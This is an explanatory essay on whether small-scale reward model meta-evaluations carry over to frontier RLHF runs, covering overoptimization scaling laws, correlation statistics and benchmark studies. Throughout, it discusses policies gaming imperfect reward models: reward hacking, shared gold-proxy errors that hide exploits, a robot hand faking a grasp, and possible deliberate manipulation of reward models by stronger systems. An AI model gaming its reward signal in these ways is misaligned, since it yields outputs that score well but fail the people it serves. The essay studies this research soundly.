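# Whether small-scale tests of reward model metrics hold for frontier-scale training

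## What a reward model meta-evaluation measures, and what it would mean for it to transfer

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number for how good the response is. Developers of language models use that number as a training signal, especially in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train the first ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps: training a language model that can follow instructions, collecting human preferences and training a reward model on them, and then optimizing the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model.

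At the last step, a developer often has several reward models to choose from, built on different base models or different preference data. A large training run costs too much to repeat for each one, so the developer has to choose beforehand. The developer can score each reward model on a fixed set of test responses and pick the one with the highest score, but this works only if the score predicts how good the language model becomes after training with that reward model. Researchers have tested this with small models and short runs, and it is an open question whether their results hold for a frontier developer's run.

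### Reward models and the ways to train against them

Most reward models learn from pairs. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability that the annotator prefers response 1:

$$P(\text{1 preferred to 2}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores for the two responses. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a three-point gap gives it 95%. Training minimizes log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)) over all the pairs, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. Adding ten points to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, because both depend only on the gap.

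The language model being trained is called the policy. The mildest way to optimize it is best-of-N sampling, which leaves its weights unchanged. The policy writes N responses, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward model score. This selection still shifts the distribution of responses, and KL divergence measures by how much. It is the average, over the selected responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely each one is under best-of-N than under the original policy. For best-of-N, it depends only on N. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives it as log N − (N−1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 samples and only 5.9 for a thousand.

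Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy's weights. The policy writes a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and another network, the critic, estimates the score the policy should have expected. Each update makes responses that beat the estimate more likely and the others less likely, within a limit on how far one step may go. Developers commonly subtract a KL divergence penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, from the reward. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), applied such a penalty at every token. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, drops the critic, which is typically as large as the policy. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides the result by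 the group's standard deviation, so only responses that score above the group's average become more likely.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, using a loss derived from the Bradley-Terry formula. It needs no separate reward model, but a reward model can still supply the labels. In offline DPO, the starting policy writes all the responses before training, and the reward model sorts them into pairs. In online DPO, the policy writes new responses as it learns, and the reward model continues to label them. This difference matters when testing reward models, because in offline DPO the reward model never scores the strange responses a half-trained policy may write.

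All these methods move the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it overrates. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization and treat it as an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. To study it cheaply, they use a large fixed reward model in place of human judgment. This gold reward model labels the training data and grades the policy, while the policy optimizes against a smaller, imperfect proxy reward model trained on those labels.

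### Testing the test

A reward model meta-evaluation takes k reward models through four steps:

1. Score each reward model offline, on fixed responses, without training any policy. The result is an offline metric, for instance accuracy on *RewardBench 2*, where Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, mostly have the reward model pick the one correct response out of four.
2. Train one policy against each reward model, from the same starting point and with the same prompts.
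3. Grade the k finished policies. The grade is the downstream outcome.
4. Correlate the k offline scores with the k outcomes.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), a typical example, used GRPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy separately against each of 17 reward models. Accuracy on the paper's own benchmark, CARE, explained more than 60% of the variation among the trained policies, compared with less than 10% for accuracy on M-RewardBench, an existing multilingual benchmark. *R-Align* (2026) found a similar difference for reward models that write out their reasons before judging. Agreement with the correct label predicted the trained policies only weakly, while a score that also accounts for the reasons reached a correlation of 0.947 on one dataset. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the gap between benchmark accuracy and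 policy quality the "proxy gap". In all three papers, the metric that predicts best is the one the paper proposes, which is a reason to wait for independent replication.

The second step accounts for most of the cost. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call training and evaluating a new language model for every reward model "prohibitively expensive". This expense keeps k low and the policies small.

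### Three meanings of transfer

Suppose a developer wants to rely on a finished small study for a large run. "The result transfers" could mean that the reward model that performed best in the small runs will do so again, that the whole ranking will stay the same, or that the developer can predict how many points each reward model will add. The invented figures below show how one of these can hold while another fails. They give the improvement over the starting policy, in points on some test.

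| Reward model | Small runs | Large runs, only the winner holds | Large runs, the ranking holds but the gains collapse | Large runs, every gain halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 1.2 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

In the second column of figures, A is still the right choice, but the other three are in reverse order and the rank correlation with the small runs is only 0.2. In the next column, the order matches the small runs exactly and the ordinary correlation is 0.99, but A's lead over D has shrunk from five points to 0.3, so a developer who paid a lot for A has wasted most of the money. The developer could have forecast the gains only in the last column, and only with earlier evidence that large runs halve them. Even a good forecast does not guarantee the ranking, because a rule that is accurate to within one point cannot order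 two reward models half a point apart.

For a single run, a developer only needs to know which reward model is best, and even a rank reversal (a change in which of two reward models gives the better policy) does little harm if the two were nearly equal. The full ranking becomes important when the best model is unavailable, for example because it is too slow to run inside a training loop. The size of the gain matters for deciding whether to build a better reward model at all. Meta-evaluations mostly report a correlation, which reflects the ranking but hardly reflects the size of the gain, as the collapsed gains show.

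The developer wants to apply the metric to new reward models that no study included, so the metric must predict quality in small runs, and quality in small runs must predict quality in large ones. Even if both correlations are 0.8, the correlation between the metric and the large-run outcome can be anywhere from 0.28 to 1. It is 0.64 if the errors in the two predictions are uncorrelated, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

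### How a small study differs from a large run

Policy size is the obvious difference between small-scale tests and frontier training. Most published studies use policies of about 8 billion parameters or fewer. A stronger policy starts out with better responses, so the reward model has to detect smaller differences in quality. A benchmark built from weaker models' blunders may be a poor measure of that ability.

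The best training settings can also change as reward models grow. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that PPO with 70-billion-parameter reward models did better with a smaller KL penalty (β of 0.0325 instead of the default 0.05), while smaller reward models gained nothing from the change. The paper interprets this as a sign that better reward models are harder to overoptimize. A study that uses the same β for every reward model to keep the comparison fair may therefore underestimate the largest ones.

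The ranking of reward models can also depend on how long the policy is optimized. Suppose one reward model improves the policy quickly but has a flaw that the policy eventually exploits, while another works more slowly and has no such flaw. A short study would rank the flawed model higher, and a long run would reverse the order even if the models stayed the same size.

The effect of training length depends on the algorithm. Best-of-N with a realistic N barely moves the policy, and in offline DPO the reward model scores only responses from the starting policy. In PPO and GRPO, it scores new responses throughout training. Frick and colleagues, who used offline DPO, warn that PPO may cause more overoptimization or require different qualities in a reward model. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-N, because they found that reinforcement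 learning uses far more of it for the same amount of optimization.

Studies also differ in where they get the true grade: human votes, a gold reward model, another language model acting as judge, or tests with checkable answers. A gold reward model is cheap and consistent, but it cannot reveal mistakes it shares with the proxy. A developer whose product's success depends on human opinion should give more weight to studies that used human votes.

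The last difference is the task. Much of this literature covers single replies to chat prompts, plus mathematics and code. A large training run may include long documents or tool use over many steps, and reward models may rank differently on these tasks.

A developer who goes from a published study to a production run usually changes all six at once. If the ranking then fails, nobody can tell which change caused the failure. Realistic runs, which are close to the intended run in policy, algorithm, data and length, are therefore valuable even if the developer can do only two or three of them.

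### How much a handful of reward models can tell

The correlation in step four is usually Pearson's or Spearman's. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the k points follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman's applies the same formula to ranks, so it reaches 1 whenever a higher metric always goes with a better policy, even if the points don't form a straight line. Rudvik and Månsson (2018), in *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, address the same problem in medicine, where a slow, expensive test has many cheaper substitutes. Researchers usually validate a substitute by its correlation with the expensive test, but Rudvik and Månsson think this is not enough. One or two outliers can severely distort a Pearson correlation, and in a reward model study a single broken candidate that ruins its policy could make a poor metric look good. They also recommend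 checking repeatability, which here would mean training the same policy twice with different random seeds. If the two results differ as much as the results of two reward models do, no metric can correlate highly with the outcome.

The number of reward models, k, limits how precisely any correlation r between them can be estimated. Confidence intervals for r usually rely on Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1+r)/(1−r)), which Shieh (2021), in *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients*, describes as approximately normal with a variance of 1/(k−3). The 95% interval for z is therefore z ± 1.96/√(k−3), and r = (e^{2z}−1)/(e^{2z}+1) converts its endpoints back to correlations.

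A correlation of 0.8 measured across ten reward models has a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.95. With twenty reward models the interval narrows to 0.55 to 0.92, and with a hundred to 0.72 to 0.86. With four it runs from −0.70 to above 0.99, and with three it can't be calculated, because the formula divides by the square root of k−3, where k is the number of reward models. No developer is likely to repeat a frontier run ten times to measure this correlation at full scale, so the evidence on transfer will have to come from something else.

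The same arithmetic somewhat weakens the contrast in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. With 17 reward models, explaining 60% of the variation means a correlation of 0.77, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.91, while explaining 10% means a correlation of 0.32, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.69. These intervals overlap, but both benchmarks scored the same reward models, so a paired comparison would be more precise. The difference may well be real, though its size is quite uncertain.

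Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The formula assumes independent draws from a bivariate normal distribution, but reward models that share a base model or a training set are not independent. For correlation measures that resist outliers, *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* uses a larger variance, (1 + 0.5r²)/(k−3). Statisticians often apply the same correction to Spearman's coefficient. For ten reward models and a coefficient of 0.8, it widens the interval to between 0.24 and 0.96.

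The other problem is range restriction, where a correlation shrinks because the candidates are all similarly good. Suppose that each extra point of benchmark accuracy adds a third of a point to the quality of the policy, and that everything else about a reward model adds random scatter with a standard deviation of 3 points. In a mixed group of reward models whose accuracies have a standard deviation of 12 points, accuracy accounts for a spread of 4 points in policy quality. The total spread is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. In a shortlist of good reward models whose accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, accuracy accounts for a spread of only 1 point while the scatter is still 3. The correlation drops to 1/√10, or about 0.32, even though each point of accuracy still adds a third of a point to policy quality.

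Psychologists know this from entrance examinations, where grades exist only for the applicants who got in. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes Cyril Burt, who more than half a century ago called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an examination by how well it orders the people it has already selected. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard correction, due to Thorndike:

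$$\rho = \frac{(S/s)\,r}{\sqrt{1 + r^2\,(S^2/s^2 - 1)}}$$

where r is the correlation in the shortlist, s the standard deviation of the metric there, and S its standard deviation in the full group. With r = 0.32, s = 3 and S = 12 it returns the original 0.8. The correction assumes a straight line with even scatter. If policy quality levels off once a reward model is good enough, the correlation in the shortlist falls towards zero, and the formula will understate how well the metric does across the full group.

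A developer nearly always chooses from a shortlist, since nobody considers a bad reward model for an expensive run. A high correlation across reward models of mixed quality therefore overstates how well the metric will help the developer choose. If the scores and outcomes are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.8 means that the higher-scoring of two randomly drawn reward models gives the better policy about 80% of the time. At a correlation of 0.32, it does so about 60% of the time.

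## Gao, Schulman and Hilton: a large reward model in place of human judges

Grading many trained policies is expensive, in large part because of the human judges. In 2022, three OpenAI researchers, Gao and colleagues, replaced the judges with a gold reward model that supplied both the labels and the grades. Their paper is useful for the transfer question because it gives formulas for how quality rises and falls during optimization. A developer who can do only short runs needs something like them to say anything about a long one. The paper is not strictly a meta-evaluation, since it did not test a benchmark.

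### The synthetic setup

The gold reward model, which OpenAI trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, has 6 billion parameters. A GPT-3 policy fine-tuned on human demonstrations generates pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions. The gold model scores both responses, and the one with the higher score always counts as preferred. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 comparisons this way. They used 90% to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters and the other 10% to measure validation loss, the loss on comparisons not used in training.

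They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and graded it with the gold model throughout. They scaled the scores so that the starting policy averages zero and the gold scores have a variance of one. In nearly all the PPO runs the KL penalty was zero, so the reward did not penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point.

In every case the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The gold score peaked higher with larger proxies and with more training data, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing, whatever their size.

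### Two formulas for the rise and fall

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. The gold score then follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficient a governs the early gains, and b governs the damage from further optimization. Both must be fitted, and their values differ between the two methods. In the reinforcement learning runs, one value of a fit every proxy size, while b decreased smoothly as the proxy grew. This pattern let Gao and colleagues predict the peak gold score from a reward model's parameter count.

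Gao and colleagues didn't derive either formula from theory, but tried several shapes and kept the ones that fitted and extrapolated best. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but a version without that flaw extrapolated substantially worse.

They tested the best-of-N formula properly, settling on it after seeing data up to N = 1,000 and then running an experiment up to N = 60,000. They report that it predicted the results accurately. This is impressive, but using 60 times as many samples extended the test by only about 30% in d, the variable the formula uses. KL grows only with the logarithm of N, so it rose from about 6 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural) to about 10, and d rose from 2.4 to 3.2.

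The reinforcement learning formula got a weaker test. Gao and colleagues fitted it to the early part of each run and compared its predictions with the later part, but they had already seen complete runs when they chose its form.

### Why small errors grow in long runs

To find where a reinforcement learning run peaks, set the slope of its formula to zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = e^{a/b-1}, \qquad \text{KL}^* = e^{2(a/b-1)}$$

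The location of the peak depends exponentially on the ratio a/b. If the ratio is 3.0, the peak comes at e⁴, or about 55 nats. If it is 3.3, the peak comes at e^4.6, or about 99 nats, so a 10% error in the ratio moves the peak by 82%. In the best-of-N formula, where d* is a/(2b), the same error moves the peak by only 21%.

The practical harm depends on how long the run continues. The table gives the gold score from the formula, in multiples of b, at three distances.

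| a/b | Peak | Score at 55 nats | Score at 99 nats | Score at 400 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 55 nats | 7.4 | 7.0 | 0.1 |
| 3.3 | 99 nats | 9.6 | 10.0 | 6.1 |

A developer who believes the ratio is 3.3 when it is really 3.0, and stops at 99 nats, loses only about 6% of the achievable gain, because the curve is flat near its top. A developer who makes the same mistake but trains to 400 nats expects to keep 61% of the best possible gain and instead loses nearly all of it. Short runs can't easily show which ratio is correct, because they end before the curves diverge.

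The formula also implies that a short run will rank two reward models correctly if they share the same a. Their scores then differ by (b₂ − b₁) d log d, which never changes sign once d exceeds 1, so whichever leads at 5 nats still leads at 500. If the formula holds, a short run is enough to rank proxies that differ only in size, as they did in the study's main comparison.

A real shortlist contains reward models with different base models and different data, so there is no reason to expect them to have the same value of a. In an invented example, reward model A has a = 1.2 and b = 0.4, while B has a = 1.0 and b = 0.3. At 20 nats A leads by 2.69 to 2.46, so someone who stopped testing there would choose A. The curves cross at 55 nats, and at 150 nats B leads by 3.04 to 2.42.

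### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, each optimized against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started better and gained less. Contrary to their expectations, it did not exploit the proxy any sooner. Both policies reached their best gold score at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

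If the safe amount of optimization were the same at every policy size, a developer could find it on a small policy and apply it to a large one. But Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, a factor of five apart, which they list as a limitation. The two sizes also matched when optimization was measured in KL, not in training steps. The 6-billion-parameter policy had a lower KL after the same number of steps, so copying the step count from the small run would stop the larger one too early.

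The training settings add to the uncertainty. Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO hyperparameters and say that other values might produce different trends. Adding a KL penalty acted like stopping training early. The gold score levelled off sooner, but at any given KL it was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the setup using open models, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 1.4 billion and proxies of up to 1.3 billion. They reproduced the original results qualitatively, so the rise and fall is not specific to OpenAI's models. With a single reward model and noisy labels, they needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, which reduced performance considerably. They also had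 to double PPO training from 3,000 steps to 6,000 for their largest reward models, because the policy improved more slowly against them. A study that used 3,000 steps for every reward model would have measured the largest ones while the policy was still improving.

### Validation loss as a predictor

One part of the 2022 paper comes close to a meta-evaluation. Gao and colleagues guessed that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, even if one was large and trained on little data and the other was small and trained on a lot. If so, a developer could choose between reward models by validation loss, an offline metric that takes almost no compute, and ignore their size and the amount of training data.

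They found only weak evidence for this. The comparison used best-of-N with N = 1,000, which gives a KL divergence of about 6 nats, far less than a long PPO run. The conditions also favoured validation loss, because the held-out comparisons came from the same policy and the same gold model as the training data. Conditions are less favourable for a public benchmark, which uses other prompts and other models' responses.

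Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found even less of a relationship in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They studied DPO and two relatives with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. In all three, the policy implies a reward model, in which a response's reward is the amount by which training has raised its log-probability. They trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL constraint, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with the ones in the dataset. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implied reward model had little or no correlation with the quality of the policy. For IPO there was a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models were better at both, and there was no relationship among models of the same size. A meta-evaluation that mixes model sizes can therefore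 make a poor metric look good.

They also found that the smallest policy began to overoptimize almost immediately and drifted further from its starting point under the same constraint, while the largest overoptimized less and, with IPO, hardly at all. I don't think this conflicts with Gao and colleagues' result on policy size, though it seems to.

In DPO, a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstand optimization better. Experiments with direct alignment therefore can't separate the effect of policy size from the effect of reward model size.

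The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well. The two forms diverge only at distances the data did not cover. Rafailov and colleagues lacked the compute to try larger models.

### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model's labels are always consistent, whereas human annotators typically agree with each other only 60–75% of the time, according to Coste and colleagues. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters by training and grading policies with three kinds of feedback: human votes, a single GPT-4 prompt, and a pool of 13 simulated annotators with 25% of the training labels flipped at random. Quality rose and then fell with human votes and with the noisy pool. It never fell with the single GPT-4 prompt, although that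 prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Grading with the single prompt also put best-of-1,024 far ahead of PPO, a ranking that strongly disagreed with the human results.

Label noise can't be the only cause of overoptimization, since Gao and colleagues saw plenty of it with perfectly consistent labels. Their proxies were much smaller than the gold model, and that alone may have made them exploitable. Still, the peak probably comes later with noise-free labels than it would with human labels.

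The gold and proxy reward models can also share errors. If both overrate confident answers, a policy that learns to sound confident gains on both scores, and the experiment records an improvement where a person would see none. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models might keep the synthetic results from carrying over to real settings. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) show in *Helping or Herding?* that such shared errors are common. They combined several reward models so that each could compensate for the others' mistakes, but some reward hacking survived because all the models made similar mistakes, even when they came from separate pretraining runs. In a meta-evaluation, shared errors can distort the ranking as well as the gains, because a candidate built on the same base model as the gold model may win partly by making the same errors.

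Heavy optimization makes the problem worse. The gold model is itself a neural network trained on ordinary responses, and a policy far from its starting point writes responses unlike any of them, so the gold model's grades are least reliable at high KL, where long runs end up. Some exploits would also fool people. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball, and they call the gap between labels and real intent the main limitation of their work. They also note that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

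### What the design makes possible

These experiments would be impractical with human judges. For a single best-of-N evaluation, Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them all, which took about 700 hours on an A100 GPU. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers about 30 cents per comparison. At that price, one human judgment for each of those 12.5 million responses would cost $3.75 million and would produce only one curve for one reward model. With a gold model as the judge, researchers can vary the proxy's size, its data and the policy one at a time, and repeat a run when they doubt the result.

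Some direct evidence also suggests that simulated feedback ranks systems in the right order. When Dubois and colleagues compared eleven systems in simulation and with human feedback, the rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 when they excluded models they had not trained themselves. However, the systems differed mostly in training method, not in reward model. The gains transferred much less well. A PPO policy trained on the noisy simulated labels won 43% of human comparisons against a fixed reference model, slightly below the 44% for its starting point, while one trained on human labels won 55%. A developer could have used the simulation to choose PPO, but not to predict how well it would perform.

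### A 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use the design to ask how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for this. The new answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget.

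The argument makes the simplifying assumption that the true reward of every response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws lies about σ√(2 log m) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and carry no information about any others, so even a perfect learner can gain only about σ√(2 log M), less a correction for responses that don't suit the prompt. A policy that may move only K nats from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K). Because the smaller limit applies, a developer should let K grow in step with log M, since too small a K wastes data and too large a K risks overoptimization.

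Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on those labels. The gold model belongs to the Llama family and the proxies to Qwen3, which should reduce their shared errors but can't remove them. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score over a range of optimization strengths, then fitted a curve through ten values of M.

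The square root of log M explained 95–99% of the variation, and it still fit when they added realistic noise that changed about a third of the labels. Plain log M did nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The two rules predict different gains for larger datasets. If a developer collected a hundred times more data than the largest experiment used, the extra gain would be 59% of the gain seen between 600 and 300,000 comparisons under the square-root rule, and 74% under plain log M.

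These experiments also fall well short of a long reinforcement learning run. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N with up to 8,192 responses, and exponential tilting, which gives each of those 8,192 responses a weight that rises exponentially with its proxy score. Tilting imitates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, without training a policy. Unlike PPO, it can't move more than log 8,192, or 9 nats, from the starting distribution over the sampled responses, or produce a response that the starting policy did not already write. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

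## Wen et al. and Kim et al.: benchmark accuracy against the loss in policy quality

Developers choosing among published reward models usually look at benchmark accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher. One widely used benchmark, RewardBench, contains prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether this accuracy predicts how much quality a policy loses by training against an imperfect reward model. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 ways of building a benchmark to find which best predicts this loss. Both groups used policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

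### Ten reward models from one dataset

Wen et al. needed reward models of varying quality and a known truth to judge them against. They took about 112,000 public preference pairs and made ten versions of the training set, flipping a different share of the labels in each so that the rejected response counted as the chosen one. Labels flipped in one version were also flipped in every version with a larger share, so a version with 10% flipped and one with 30% flipped would disagree on 20% of the labels. They then trained one reward model on each version, starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and optimized a policy against each reward model, starting from the same Llama model.

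Each of the ten reward models serves in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as its proxies, which gives 90 proxy-gold pairs from only ten policies. But nine of the ten gold models were trained on partly wrong labels, and all of them are the same size as their proxies. Coste and colleagues note that researchers generally choose a much larger gold model to imitate the complexity of human preferences.

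The outcome is the policy's regret, the quality it loses because it trained on the proxy and not on the gold model. Let J(π) be the average gold score of a policy π. Among all policies within a given KL divergence of the starting one, some policy has the highest J and some policy the lowest, and

$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = \frac{J_{\max} - J(\pi)}{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}$$

so regret is 0 for the best reachable policy and 1 for the worst. Nobody can find those two policies in practice. Wen and colleagues therefore compute a substitute, the normalised drop ratio:

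$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here π₀ is the starting policy, π was optimized against the proxy, and π* was optimized against the gold model with the same settings. If the gold score starts at 0 and reaches 2.0 with the gold model but only 1.5 with the proxy, the ratio is 0.75. A higher ratio is better, despite the name. A ratio of 1 means no loss, and a negative ratio means that training against the proxy made the policy worse.

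### How well accuracy predicted regret

Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench and optimized the policies on its 2,733 distinct prompts. For best-of-N they used N = 1,280, which puts the resulting policy about 6.2 nats from the starting one. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the ratio was 0.753 for best-of-N and 0.610 for PPO without a KL penalty. Kendall's coefficients were 0.656 and 0.465, which means higher accuracy went with a smaller loss in 83% of comparisons for best-of-N and 73% for PPO.

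Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. A correlation of 0.75 isn't weak by the usual standards, but it is less useful for picking the best proxy than it sounds. They also took the most accurate proxy for each gold model and recorded where its policy ranked among the nine. The average of 1/rank was 0.633 for best-of-N and 0.517 for PPO. Choosing at random would give 0.31, and always choosing the second-best policy would give 0.5.

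The 90 pairs also contain less information than 90 independent observations, because they come from only ten reward models and ten policies. The Pearson correlation with best-of-N was 0.752, for which Fisher's formula gives an interval of 0.65 to 0.83 with 90 observations and 0.23 to 0.94 with ten. The correct interval is wider than the first and narrower than the second.

An appendix gives a rough idea of how repeatable the results are. It varies the KL penalty with the same reward models, and the row with no penalty repeats the main PPO setting. The Spearman correlation is 0.484 in that row but 0.610 in the main results. Whatever the reason, this gap is larger than most of the effects the paper reports for different test sets. Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.05 increased the Spearman correlation from 0.484 to 0.669 but lowered the average reciprocal rank from 0.516 to 0.396. The higher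 penalty made the overall ranking more predictable, but a developer who needs only the best reward model would have been worse off with it.

### Why equally accurate reward models differ

Wen and colleagues found that reward models with nearly the same accuracy could give policies with quite different regret. They compared this with a simple theory in which the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Optimizing against such a proxy partly selects for lucky noise, so only a share s of the gain in proxy score is real. They solved for the relationship between s and the accuracy A numerically, but a standard result on the normal distribution gives it exactly:

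$$s = \sin^2\!\big(\pi\,(A - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

At 60% accuracy, a tenth of the gain in proxy score is real. At 75%, half is real, and at 90%, nine tenths. If this theory were complete, a developer would need to know only the accuracy, and the gold score would never fall, because it would always rise by a fixed fraction of the gain in proxy score.

The measured points didn't all lie on this curve. When the gold reward model was trained on unflipped labels, the gold score hardly fell with more best-of-N optimization, much as the theory predicts. When the gold model was trained with 15% of the labels flipped, the gold score fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as ones in the first group.

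Part of the explanation may be that accuracy counts every error equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified policy with a single prompt, that an error on a response the policy almost never writes has little effect on training. Scoring a mediocre response too low can help, because it keeps the policy from settling on that response. Shang, Strauss and colleagues built versions of accuracy that account for these effects. These usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was still sometimes weak.

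### Prompts, responses and the size of the test

Wen and colleagues then changed the test set to see what made accuracy more or less predictive. With best-of-N, regret on mathematics had a correlation of 0.610 with accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only 0.244 with accuracy on code prompts. With PPO, regret on mathematics had a correlation of 0.145 with accuracy on mathematics prompts and 0.313 with accuracy on safety prompts. They suggest that different kinds of prompts influence each other during PPO because all of them update the same weights. Paraphrasing the test prompts with GPT-4o made little difference for best-of-N, but it steadily weakened the Spearman correlation for PPO.

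Testing the reward model on responses from the policy it will train gave the lowest correlation of the four response models for best-of-N (0.644) and the highest for PPO (0.648). The original RewardBench responses, which came from many models, gave 0.753 for best-of-N and 0.610 for PPO. The PPO improvement is smaller than the variation between resampled test sets.

The quality of the responses had a larger effect. Wen and colleagues ranked many responses to each prompt by gold score and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy predicted best-of-N results better on pairs of middling and poor responses, and PPO results better on pairs of good and middling ones. They attribute this to PPO optimizing the policy harder, so that the reward model has to compare good responses for more of the run. If that is right, a benchmark that works for short runs will contain too many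 easy comparisons for long ones.

Going from two to five responses per prompt raised the correlation slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. For a fixed total number of responses, adding responses per prompt generally worked better than adding prompts. But ranking five responses takes more human comparisons than ranking two. When Wen and colleagues held the number of comparisons fixed and added realistic annotation noise, extra responses still helped for best-of-N, with quickly diminishing returns, but did not help significantly for PPO.

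### Kim et al.: judging the benchmark by overoptimization

Kim and colleagues used 14 open reward models instead of synthetic ones, nine that score a whole response and five process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They worked on mathematics, where a correct answer can stand in for human preference. Because a benchmark that predicts best-of-N well may predict PPO badly, they used the degree of overoptimization, γ, instead of tuning a benchmark directly to either.

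To measure it, they drew 1,024 solutions to each of the 500 problems in the MATH500 test set and let the reward model choose among growing numbers of them. They then fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-N formula to two curves, the true reward f and the proxy reward g, both as functions of d, the square root of the KL divergence. With k as the largest distance reached,

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

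A γ of zero means that the two curves coincide. The name is slightly misleading, because γ measures the gap between the curves rather than a fall in true reward. If the proxy curve is always twice the true one, γ is 1 even if the true reward never stops rising.

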